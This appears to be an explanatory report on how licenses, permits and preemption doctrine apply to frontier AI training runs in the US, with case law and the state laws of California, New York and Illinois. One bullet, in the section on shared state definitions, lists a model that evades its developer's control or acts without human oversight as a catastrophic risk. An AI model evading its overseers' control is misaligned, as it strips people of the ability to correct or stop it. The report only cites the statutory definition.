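# Overlapping licenses and permits for training frontier AI

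## Which approvals can a frontier training run need?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day; the models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. A company produces one through a training run, a single long computation in which specialized chips adjust billions or trillions of numbers until the model gets good at predicting its training data. Training requires chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity, and some governments also want to know what dangers the finished model might pose. Different authorities oversee each of these matters. A developer therefore has to ask whether approval from one authority removes the need for approval from another, and what happens when it needs several.

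As of 4 December 2026, a developer in the United States needs no government license to begin training a frontier model. It does need permission for many of the activities surrounding training, and it can have to deal with the government again when it wants to release the model.

### Why a computation needs a building permit

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides AI development into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model on it, and deploying the model to users. When training starts, the model is a set of random numbers and has no abilities. All its later abilities come from the computation done during training, so developers keep increasing the amount of computation.

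A frontier training run can need county zoning approval because it requires a large data center. Suppose a run takes 10^26 operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. One chip would need almost 8,000 years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, which would draw about 40 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. A 200-megawatt site could hold about 140,000 of the same chips and finish in about three weeks. Newer chips do more work per watt, so these figures are only a rough guide.

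This section covers three kinds of rules. Compute rules govern who may have the chips and which countries they may go to. Safety rules address the harm a model could do and what its developer must do about it. Siting rules govern the data center's use of land, fuel, water and grid power.

Siting rules aren't about AI as such, and voters seem to see them that way. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that there were roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters complained mostly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

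### What people mean by "approval"

The word covers several arrangements that work quite differently, and only some of them can hold up a run.

A license, or permit, is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A company that wants large gas turbines beside its data center usually has to get an air permit before it starts building.

A company that files a notification can proceed without waiting for the regulator's approval. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires this kind of filing. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely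 held, its owners.

California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The statute defines this as documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The developer writes the framework and must follow it, but does not need an official to approve it.

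CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that Illinois S.B. 315 requires a third-party audit. California only asks developers to disclose whether they had one.

The last arrangement is an authority's power to halt something already under way. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls this way against Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. CSIS describes a directive that blocked access for people who are not US citizens, while the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the models' removal from public access altogether. Either way, the government interrupted the distribution of models that Anthropic had already trained.

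California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### Compute thresholds, and a gap of ten

Most safety rules for frontier models apply only above a compute threshold, which is a number of training operations. An operation is one basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains that the total measures the computational work that went into the model. A slow cluster that runs for a year can therefore cross the same threshold as a fast one that runs for three weeks. The total is easy to mistake for a speed because engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, and CSIS makes this mistake when it defines the term.

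Legislators like the measure because it gives a clear line. *Beyond FLOPs* argues that a test with several qualitative parts would leave companies unsure whether the law covered them. The drawback is that the law regulates the amount of computation, while people care about what the model can do.

California and New York both set their thresholds above 10^26 operations. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both states count later training and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) as well as the original run. The stricter tier of the EU's AI Act starts at 10^25 operations, and the EU can also designate smaller models for that tier.

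The state threshold of 10^26 is ten times the EU's 10^25. On the 200-megawatt site above, a run would pass 10^25 on about its second day and 10^26 on about its twentieth. A model whose training stopped at 3 × 10^25 would fall within the EU's stricter tier but outside both state laws. If the developer then used another 8 × 10^25 to improve the model, it would pass the state threshold too, perhaps months after the original run ended.

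Revenue also matters, because California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with investor funding but little revenue could train the same model on the same chips and have much lighter duties.

### One developer, from building site to sale

A hypothetical American company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to build a 200-megawatt data center in the United States, with gas turbines on site, and to train a model there using slightly more than 10^26 operations. It does business in California, New York and Illinois, and plans to sell the model in Europe.

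The company first needs chips. Buying them in the United States and running them there does not ordinarily require an export license, because those licenses govern shipments abroad. If the company had put part of the cluster in a country that U.S. export controls cover, it would have needed the Commerce Department's permission for that part.

The company then needs a site, which requires permits from several offices, each with its own grounds for refusal. Once the building has power, the safety rules require the company to prepare documents and submit a filing. The federal government becomes involved again shortly before release, through a nominally voluntary review. European law applies when the company offers the model in Europe.

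| Authority | What it requires | Stage | Can it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | License to export controlled chips | Hardware | Not a run on chips bought and used in the US |
| City or county | Zoning and building approval | Before construction | Yes, at that site |
| Air and water agencies | Permits for turbines and, in many places, water use | Before construction or operation | Yes, if the site cannot run without them |
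| Utility or grid operator | Connection agreement | Before the site draws grid power | Yes, unless the site makes enough of its own |
| California | Published safety framework | Ongoing | No |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Before development in the state | No merits review, though the filing is compulsory |
| Illinois | Third-party audit | Ongoing | No |
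| Federal agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review | Before release | No |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Risk assessment, mitigation and security | For sale in the EU | Not a run in the US; it can act against sales in Europe |

As the right-hand column shows, every authority that can keep this run from starting has a mandate over land, air, water or electricity, and none has a mandate over AI risk. The bodies that do deal with AI risk can demand documents, and some can impose penalties, but they cannot stop the run from starting. Refusing a site also does little to address concerns about the model, since the company can move the same run to another county.

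### No license to train, so far

The law distinguishes training a model from releasing it, though public argument about AI licensing often treats the two as one. S.B. 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, except when the access is for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore finish a model and use it internally for months without deploying it in this sense.

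In 2026 nearly all federal action concerned the release of models. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, national security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and developers may volunteer an unreleased model for review (Reddy 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

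The Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank critical of the administration, argues that a licensing system developed anyway. Its best evidence is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to do so. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The government's request came two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, so OpenAI's compliance is hard to call purely voluntary. But the request concerned who could use a finished model, and nothing in the episode shows that the government delayed a training run.

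New York comes closest to a legal precondition for training. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*, no large frontier developer may operate in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A developer operating there without one would be breaking the law even before it began training. The statement identifies the company and its owners, but the company does not have to show that its planned model is safe. Governor Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

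As of 4 December 2026, no enacted federal law in the United States requires a license to begin training, and neither do the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois or the EU's AI Act. The evidence is thinner elsewhere. AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries* (2026), from the University of Zurich, record that Australia dropped its proposal for mandatory guardrails in December 2025 in favor of a National AI Plan. They also describe general AI bills in Brazil and Colombia, still before legislators in mid-2025, that would tie duties to a system's risk but not require a license to train. No such license requirement is known anywhere, but most countries, including China, were not checked for this report, so one may exist.

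### The idea of licensing the run

Licensing was close to a mainstream proposal in 2023, and OpenAI itself argued for it. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a legislative framework whose first item was a licensing regime. It would cover "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). Companies would register with an independent oversight body that could audit them, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The senators identified the models by example, whereas later bills count the computing operations used in training.

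In January 2024, Smith analyzed what such a license might apply to. In his example, Microsoft holds a license for the data center, OpenAI holds another to train a model there, and OpenAI then applies for a third to deploy the model. Even a purpose-built scheme could therefore require three approvals for a single model. Smith also considered a single license granted before development begins, with conditions that last through deployment, and a deployment license that would require a review of how the developer had trained the model.

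He argued that licensing should cover training as well as release because a rival state can steal a model from a poorly secured cluster before any release rule applies. He also acknowledged that the license would depend on passing tests when methods for testing models were still at an early stage, and that overly complex rules could entrench the few companies able to comply with them.

Congress did not pass a licensing requirement, and for a while its members proposed other measures instead. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal themselves introduced a bill for a federal evaluation program with a 10^26 threshold. Its stated aim was to give legislators empirical data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would license the auditors of frontier developers. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would require notification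 and a waiting period. Developers would have to register their models and give the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

In September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, revived the idea of a permit to train. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) explains that companies would need federal authorization to develop advanced models and a further approval to deploy them. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) gives the threshold as 10^25, which the head of a new federal department would adjust every year. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, when Democrats won control of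 both chambers. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

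## When does a federal permit override state and local rules?

A federal permit overrides a state or local rule only where federal law displaces that rule, and most federal permits displace very little. If Congress created a license to train frontier models, a licensed developer could still need county zoning approval for its data center and might still have to publish a safety framework under California's S.B. 53. The outcome would depend on the licensing statute and how much state and local law Congress meant it to displace.

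When federal law overrides a state or local rule, lawyers call it preemption. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes valid federal law superior to state law. Cities and counties get their powers from their states, so courts apply the same tests to a county zoning code as to a state statute.

### The tests, in order

A judge deciding whether a state rule survives can work through four questions.

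1. Does the federal government have a law in force on the point? A statute counts, and so does a regulation that an agency adopted under powers Congress gave it. Without one, there is nothing to do the preempting.
2. Does the statute name the state rules that it displaces? This is express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services."
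3. Has Congress taken over the whole subject? This is field preemption, which courts infer from federal regulation so thorough that it leaves states no room. A state rule inside the field falls even if it agrees with every federal rule.
4. Does the state rule conflict with federal law? It does if nobody could obey both (impossibility), or if the state rule would get in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve (obstacle preemption).

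If federal law exists but does none of these things, the state rule stands and the company has to satisfy both governments.

Field preemption is usually narrower than people expect. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) says that courts rarely if ever define a field so broadly that it covers all state regulation of an important new technology. Express preemption clauses can be narrow too. Bullock notes that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended state control of air fares, but states kept their laws on airport zoning and on liability for damaged luggage.

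Suppose Congress licensed training runs on safety grounds without including a preemption clause, and a county then refused the data center because its turbines were too loud. The county would very likely win, because the federal statute regulates models rather than noise and the developer can obey the county by building somewhere else. S.B. 53 would be a harder case, because it covers the same subject as the license. The developer could argue that Congress had occupied the field of frontier model safety, or that a second set of safety duties obstructed a single national review. Either argument might succeed if the federal scheme were detailed enough, but the developer could not safely rely on either.

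Congress can't simply order state legislatures to leave a subject alone. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history of how Congress handled earlier technologies, note that the Supreme Court requires a federal scheme that regulates private actors. That requirement is looser than it sounds, since the Court explained in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, that the Airline Deregulation Act met it by giving airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules.

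### Savings clauses, floors and ceilings

Many large regulatory statutes also contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws that Congress leaves in force. This clause can preserve many of the state laws that the preemption clause appears to override, so the two have to be read together.

A savings clause doesn't always protect state law, though. The one in the federal car-safety statute preserved liability under common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had no airbag and sued, arguing that Honda should have fitted one. But the federal regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint so that airbags would be introduced gradually. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that her suit would obstruct that plan and that the savings clause did not protect suits that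 conflicted with it.

Preemption clauses come in two main designs. Floor preemption displaces weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones standing, as the Clean Air Act does for power plants and factories. Ceiling preemption bars states from going beyond the federal standard, as the same act does for emissions from new cars, with an exception for California. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, California got the exception because it had limited car emissions first. When Congress overrode the states' rules in 1967, it let California alone apply for a waiver. Food labeling got a mixed arrangement, in which states could enforce the federal rules but not change them.

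Under a federal ceiling, a developer's federal license would be nearly sufficient on the subject it covered. Under a federal floor, the developer would also have to meet whatever requirements the strictest state added, unless it was prepared to give up that state's market. Proposals now before Congress differ on which design to use.

### A permit lifts one prohibition

When Congress has not said whether a federal permit overrides state and local rules, courts start by assuming that the permit removes only the prohibition it was issued under. For example, federal inspectors had approved and licensed the boilers on the Huron Portland Cement Company's Great Lakes ships, but Detroit prosecuted the company when the boilers put out more smoke in port than the city's code allowed. The company objected that the city was punishing it for using equipment the federal government had licensed.

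The Supreme Court sided with the city in *Huron Portland Cement v. Detroit* (1960). Federal inspectors had checked whether the ships' boilers were safe for the people aboard, while Detroit's smoke code was meant to protect the air its residents breathed. The federal license lifted the federal ban on sailing without one, but it did not exempt the ships from the smoke code.

The official who grants a permit examines the risks listed in the statute and normally cannot excuse a violation of another authority's law. An engineer who approves a turbine's emissions hasn't considered its noise, and a federal reviewer who clears a model for release hasn't considered the county's water supply. This reasoning applies even more strongly to state permits, because a state cannot waive a federal requirement unless Congress allows it.

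### Nuclear plants: safety is federal, the rest is not

Nuclear power is a hard test for that default, because the federal government controls reactor safety almost completely. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a working method for disposing of high-level waste. No such method existed, and the utility PG&E sued.

In *PG&E v. State Energy Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety, so a state could not ban reactors because it thought them dangerous. The Court upheld California's law anyway, because the state had given an economic reason for it. Reactors with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down, and customers would pay for the shutdowns. States had always decided whether they needed a new power plant and whether the price was reasonable. The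 federal license meant that a plant was safe enough to build, but it didn't require anyone to build it.

A year later the Court considered a claim for harm caused by a federally licensed plant. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974 tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment. She died in a car crash days later, and her father sued over the contamination. A jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

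A federal license can stop a state from writing safety rules without stopping its juries from awarding punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that federal nuclear regulation did not bar such awards. Kerr-McGee had a good argument that because punitive damages exist to punish and deter unsafe conduct, a state that awards them is regulating nuclear safety, which the Court had just barred states from doing. But when Congress set up insurance for nuclear accidents, it had assumed that victims could sue under state law, and the majority concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate the inconsistency.

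The line between safety and economics gives states a reason to disguise their motives. Virginia bans uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine a very large deposit there argued that the ban was really a nuclear safety rule. Federal law regulates the milling of uranium ore and the storage of the radioactive waste, but not mining on private land. The company said the lawmakers' real concern was the milling.

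The company lost *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) by 6 to 3, with no majority opinion. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, refused to inquire into legislators' hidden motives. Justice Ginsburg and two others reasoned more narrowly that Virginia had regulated an activity the federal agency did not license. Either approach would hurt a developer that tried to defeat a county's data center moratorium by showing that the moratorium's supporters were really afraid of AI.

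### Dams: a license that does displace state rules

A federal hydroelectric license has much more force against the states. In the 1940s an Iowa cooperative planned to dam the Cedar River and send most of its water by canal to a power plant near the Mississippi. Iowa required a state permit for dams, and anyone who took water from a river had to return it at the nearest practicable place, which this design did not do. The Federal Power Commission dismissed the application because the cooperative hadn't shown that it complied with state law.

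The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *First Iowa* (1946). Requiring the state permit would have given Iowa a veto over a project that Congress had placed under the Commission's authority. The Federal Power Act had a savings clause for state water law, but the Court read it as covering only rights to use water for purposes such as irrigation or city supply.

*California v. FERC* (1990) concerned how much water a small project on Rock Creek had to leave in the stream for fish. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had replaced the Power Commission, licensed the project with a minimum flow of 11 to 15 cubic feet per second. California wanted to raise the minimum to 30 to 60, a much smaller demand than a veto. A unanimous Court held that the federal figure governed, although it acknowledged that the question would have been close without *First Iowa*.

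A federal dam license overrides more state rules than a reactor license does, mainly because Congress told the two agencies to decide different things. The nuclear regulator reviews radiation hazards and leaves others to decide whether the plant is worth having. The power commissioners had to weigh the whole project, including how much water to leave in the river, so a state that set its own figure was overruling a decision they had already made. For AI, this suggests that a federal license would most readily displace state rules on matters that the federal reviewer was assigned to settle.

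States have since used Section 401 of the Clean Water Act to avoid the result in the dam cases. It lets a state certify whether a federally licensed project will meet the state's water-quality standards. Washington State used that power to set a minimum flow for a hydroelectric project on the Dosewallips River, and the Supreme Court upheld the condition in *PUD No. 1 v. Washington Department of Ecology* (1994). California had also tried to protect fish by setting a stream flow, but Washington won because it acted under a federal statute that gave it a say in the project.

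### Drugs and devices: two approvals from one agency

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines and the riskiest medical devices. Its approval protects device makers from most state lawsuits but gives drug makers far less protection.

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar any state requirement for a medical device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic under New York law over the design and labeling of a balloon catheter, which burst in his artery when his doctor inflated it past its rated pressure. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held by 8 to 1 that the legal duties behind such a lawsuit count as state requirements. Patients can still sue over a breach of the federal rules.

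The depth of the FDA's review also mattered. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each full application for a device like Riegel's. Most devices reach the market through a shorter review, in which the maker only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Those reviews took about 20 hours, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court had held that the same preemption clause did not bar lawsuits over such a device. The voluntary federal reviews of frontier models impose no binding standard, so they are an even weaker basis for preemption than the 20-hour clearance.

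In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the FDA's approval of a drug label did not override a state jury's verdict that the label's warning was inadequate. Diana Levine of Vermont had lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected the nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it enter an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method. Congress had written no express preemption clause for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could obey both federal and state law because FDA rules let it strengthen a warning without prior approval.

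Wyeth also cited the preamble to a 2006 labeling regulation, in which the FDA declared that its approval preempted lawsuits like Levine's. The Court gave the declaration no weight because the FDA had reversed its earlier position without giving the states a chance to comment, and because the new position didn't fit the evidence of what Congress had intended. This part of *Wyeth* now matters for AI because another federal agency is making a similar declaration about state AI laws.

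### A worked example: the gas pipeline

A company that wants to build an interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from FERC under the Natural Gas Act. The certificate is one of the strongest federal permits. It lets the company take private land if it pays compensation, and courts have held that it displaces local zoning. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court even let PennEast, a certificate holder, take land in which the state held an interest. PennEast cancelled the pipeline three months later because it still didn't have New Jersey's water permits.

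The Natural Gas Act preserves states' rights under the Clean Water Act. Under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a federal permit for a project that may discharge into a state's waters cannot take effect until the state certifies the project or waives its right to do so. A state that can't reject a pipeline through zoning can therefore stop it over water quality.

New York blocked the Constitution Pipeline this way. The energy company Williams and its partners planned to run about 125 miles of pipe from the gas fields of northeastern Pennsylvania into New York. FERC approved the plan in December 2014, on condition that the company got its other permits. New York refused water-quality certification in April 2016, saying the company had not supplied enough information about how it would cross 251 streams. By then, crews in Pennsylvania had cut down trees on a family's maple syrup farm. The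 federal appeals court in New York upheld the refusal in 2017, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The company then argued that New York had missed its deadline. Section 401 gives a state at most one year to act, after which it loses its right to object. Constitution had twice withdrawn and resubmitted its application at New York's request, which was supposed to restart the year each time. In January 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in a case about dams on the Klamath River that this kind of arrangement did not restart the year. FERC applied the ruling that August and found that New York had waived its right to object.

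The company had won, at least before FERC, but six months later Williams dropped the project because the expected return no longer justified it. The second Trump administration pressed for a revival. Williams applied to New York again in 2025 but withdrew the application that November. The pipeline was still unbuilt nearly eleven years after the federal certificate was issued.

Section 401 also applies outside energy projects. A data center developer that needs a federal permit to fill in a stream or wetland must also get the state's certification.

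### Can the president preempt state AI laws alone?

A president almost certainly cannot override state rules just by signing an order. In 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to reconsider the cases of a group of Mexican prisoners, as the International Court of Justice had required. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not displace Texas law. Presidents have sometimes displaced state law through agreements with foreign governments, but a domestic order cannot do so unless Congress has authorized it.

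President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a national standard in place of "50 discordant State ones." It does not strike down any state law. It directs officials to look for other ways of doing so:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
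- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and make states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs."
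- White House advisers were to draft legislation for Congress. Their draft could not propose preempting state laws on AI compute and data center infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms.

The law firm Manatt, in *The Coming AI Preemption War*, calls the order a statement of intent, not a statute. It expects states to sue over the broadband money and to rely on *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which the Supreme Court found that Congress had coerced states by threatening their existing Medicaid funds. The FCC could in principle issue a binding regulation, and a valid regulation preempts state law just as a statute does. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, and that authority seems unlikely to extend to what AI developers report about their models.

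Congress declined to preempt the states in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The vote doesn't protect the states in court, because a rejected proposal isn't law, but it left the administration with only existing statutes to rely on.

### The FTC's theory

The FTC released its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in July 2026, nearly four months after the order's deadline. The draft argues that AI companies have led consumers to expect outputs as accurate as the technology allows, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal deceives them, which the FTC Act forbids. The FTC concludes that a state law that pushes a company into such steering is "impliedly preempted to the extent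 it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Its example was Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems.

The last step is sound. A state cannot compel a company to break federal law, and a company accused of deception cannot use such a state law as a defense. But the dispute is over whether any state has such a law, and who gets to decide that.

Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia answered in a joint comment led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026). They noted that the commission concedes the FTC Act contains no express preemption. They argued that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted, citing *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), which held that an agency can preempt only within the authority Congress has delegated to it. They also disputed the premise about consumers, arguing that consumers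 expect the products they buy to comply with the law. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, called the statement a way around the legislative process (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2026).

The best argument against the FTC's draft may come from the draft itself. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling users truthfully what its model aims at, provided the disclosure is prominent and persistent. A company could then adjust its outputs to satisfy Colorado and tell its customers that it had. The argument that it is impossible to obey both governments therefore fails unless the state forbids the disclosure.

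The obstacle argument would remain. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might say laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely by pressing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. This argument seems weaker, because a court would have to find that a general ban on deception, which has coexisted with state consumer law for decades, was meant to displace state anti-discrimination rules. Under *Wyeth*, judges would probably also give little weight to the agency's own view of preemption, though the FTC did invite comments, which the FDA had not done before changing its position.

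The theory applies even less well to frontier safety laws. A developer that publishes its safety framework under S.B. 53 is telling people what it does, which is hard to call deception. The FTC might reply that a long technical document on a website is not a prominent disclosure. That would be a reason for the developer to disclose more, but it wouldn't put S.B. 53 in conflict with federal law.

The statement is not final. Comments closed on 31 July, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 29 November. Even a final version would only state how the commission interprets the statute, and a court would have to agree with that interpretation before any state law was overridden.

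### The Colorado litigation

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination." On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. Fifteen days later, the Justice Department moved to join the case. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

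The case does not test preemption, however. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI brought its claims under the First Amendment and the Constitution's commerce, due process and equal protection clauses. The Justice Department relied on equal protection, arguing that Colorado made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity." The judge let the federal government join the case on the day it asked, because a civil rights statute gives it an automatic right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. If the Justice Department wins, Colorado's law will be invalid under the Constitution, regardless of how the FTC Act is interpreted.

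On 27 April the court approved an agreement between the parties. Colorado would not enforce the act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had until 28 days after the state adopted its final rules to make that request. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law built around notices to consumers. EPIC criticized the new law for dropping safety and testing requirements. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027. As of 16 November, the docket listed no injunction request or ruling.

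The lawsuit may have hurried Colorado's rewrite of its AI act, but Polis already had doubts about the original when he signed it, and he called a special session to amend it in August 2025, before the executive order existed. The suit hasn't established that a federal agency or a president can displace a state AI law. Manatt describes federal preemption today as "a legal argument, not an operating environment," and a company that stopped complying with state law on the assumption that it was preempted would be taking a considerable risk.

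### What limits a state when Congress has done nothing?

The Constitution restricts state laws even where no federal statute applies. It gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read that grant as an implied limit on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state generally can't discriminate against businesses from other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can still strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefit. The objection in Executive Order 14365 that some state AI laws regulate beyond state borders alludes to this doctrine.

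In the leading recent case, pork producers challenged a California ballot measure that banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the cost of new barns fell mainly on farmers who could not vote in California. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against them, but argued that a state may not control how people farm elsewhere.

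In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the pork producers, holding that no general rule forbids a state law simply because it has large practical effects outside the state. Companies that choose to sell in California can expect to meet California's conditions. The producers also lost on the *Pike* balancing test, by 5 to 4.

A frontier developer that trains in Texas and sells in California is in much the same position as the pork producers in *Ross*. California doesn't forbid the training run, but it imposes duties on companies that do business in the state, wherever their chips are. A discrimination claim would also be hard to make, since several of the largest frontier developers have their headquarters in California and S.B. 53 applies to them too. A developer could still bring a *Pike* claim, because six justices in *Ross* preserved the balancing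 test for laws that don't discriminate, and four of those six thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden. The developer would need evidence of its compliance costs, however, and publishing a safety framework costs much less than rebuilding barns.

A free speech challenge may be the more serious threat to disclosure laws. Manatt expects the Justice Department to argue that such laws compel companies to speak, and the states to answer that the laws regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. The challengers can cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court that covers California held that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A report on how a developer guards against catastrophic accidents is less politically charged than one on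 hate speech, which should help California, but the state would still have to persuade a court that the difference matters.

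## Can compliance with a federal standard satisfy state frontier AI laws?

California, New York and Illinois have put equivalence clauses into their frontier AI laws, which could let a developer meet some of its state duties by complying with a federal standard. The clauses have no effect until a state agency designates such a standard, and no agency appears to have done so as of 4 December 2026. California and New York would accept federal compliance only for reports of serious safety incidents. Illinois would also accept it for safety frameworks and audits, but its conditions are much harder for a federal standard to meet.

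### Three laws with mostly the same wording

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York statutes as sharing one regulatory template. Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two states. Under the California and New York definitions, a company that starts a training run intending to pass the compute threshold is covered from the first day.

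All three laws are about catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
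- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under S.B. 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer that materially changes its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. When it releases a model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

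Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty in each of the three laws applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would not risk that penalty.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely because Governor Hochul wanted it to. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she proposed California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, but legislators got her to accept 72 hours instead. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting and publication requirements when it writes regulations. New York's rules could therefore diverge from California's without another vote in the legislature.

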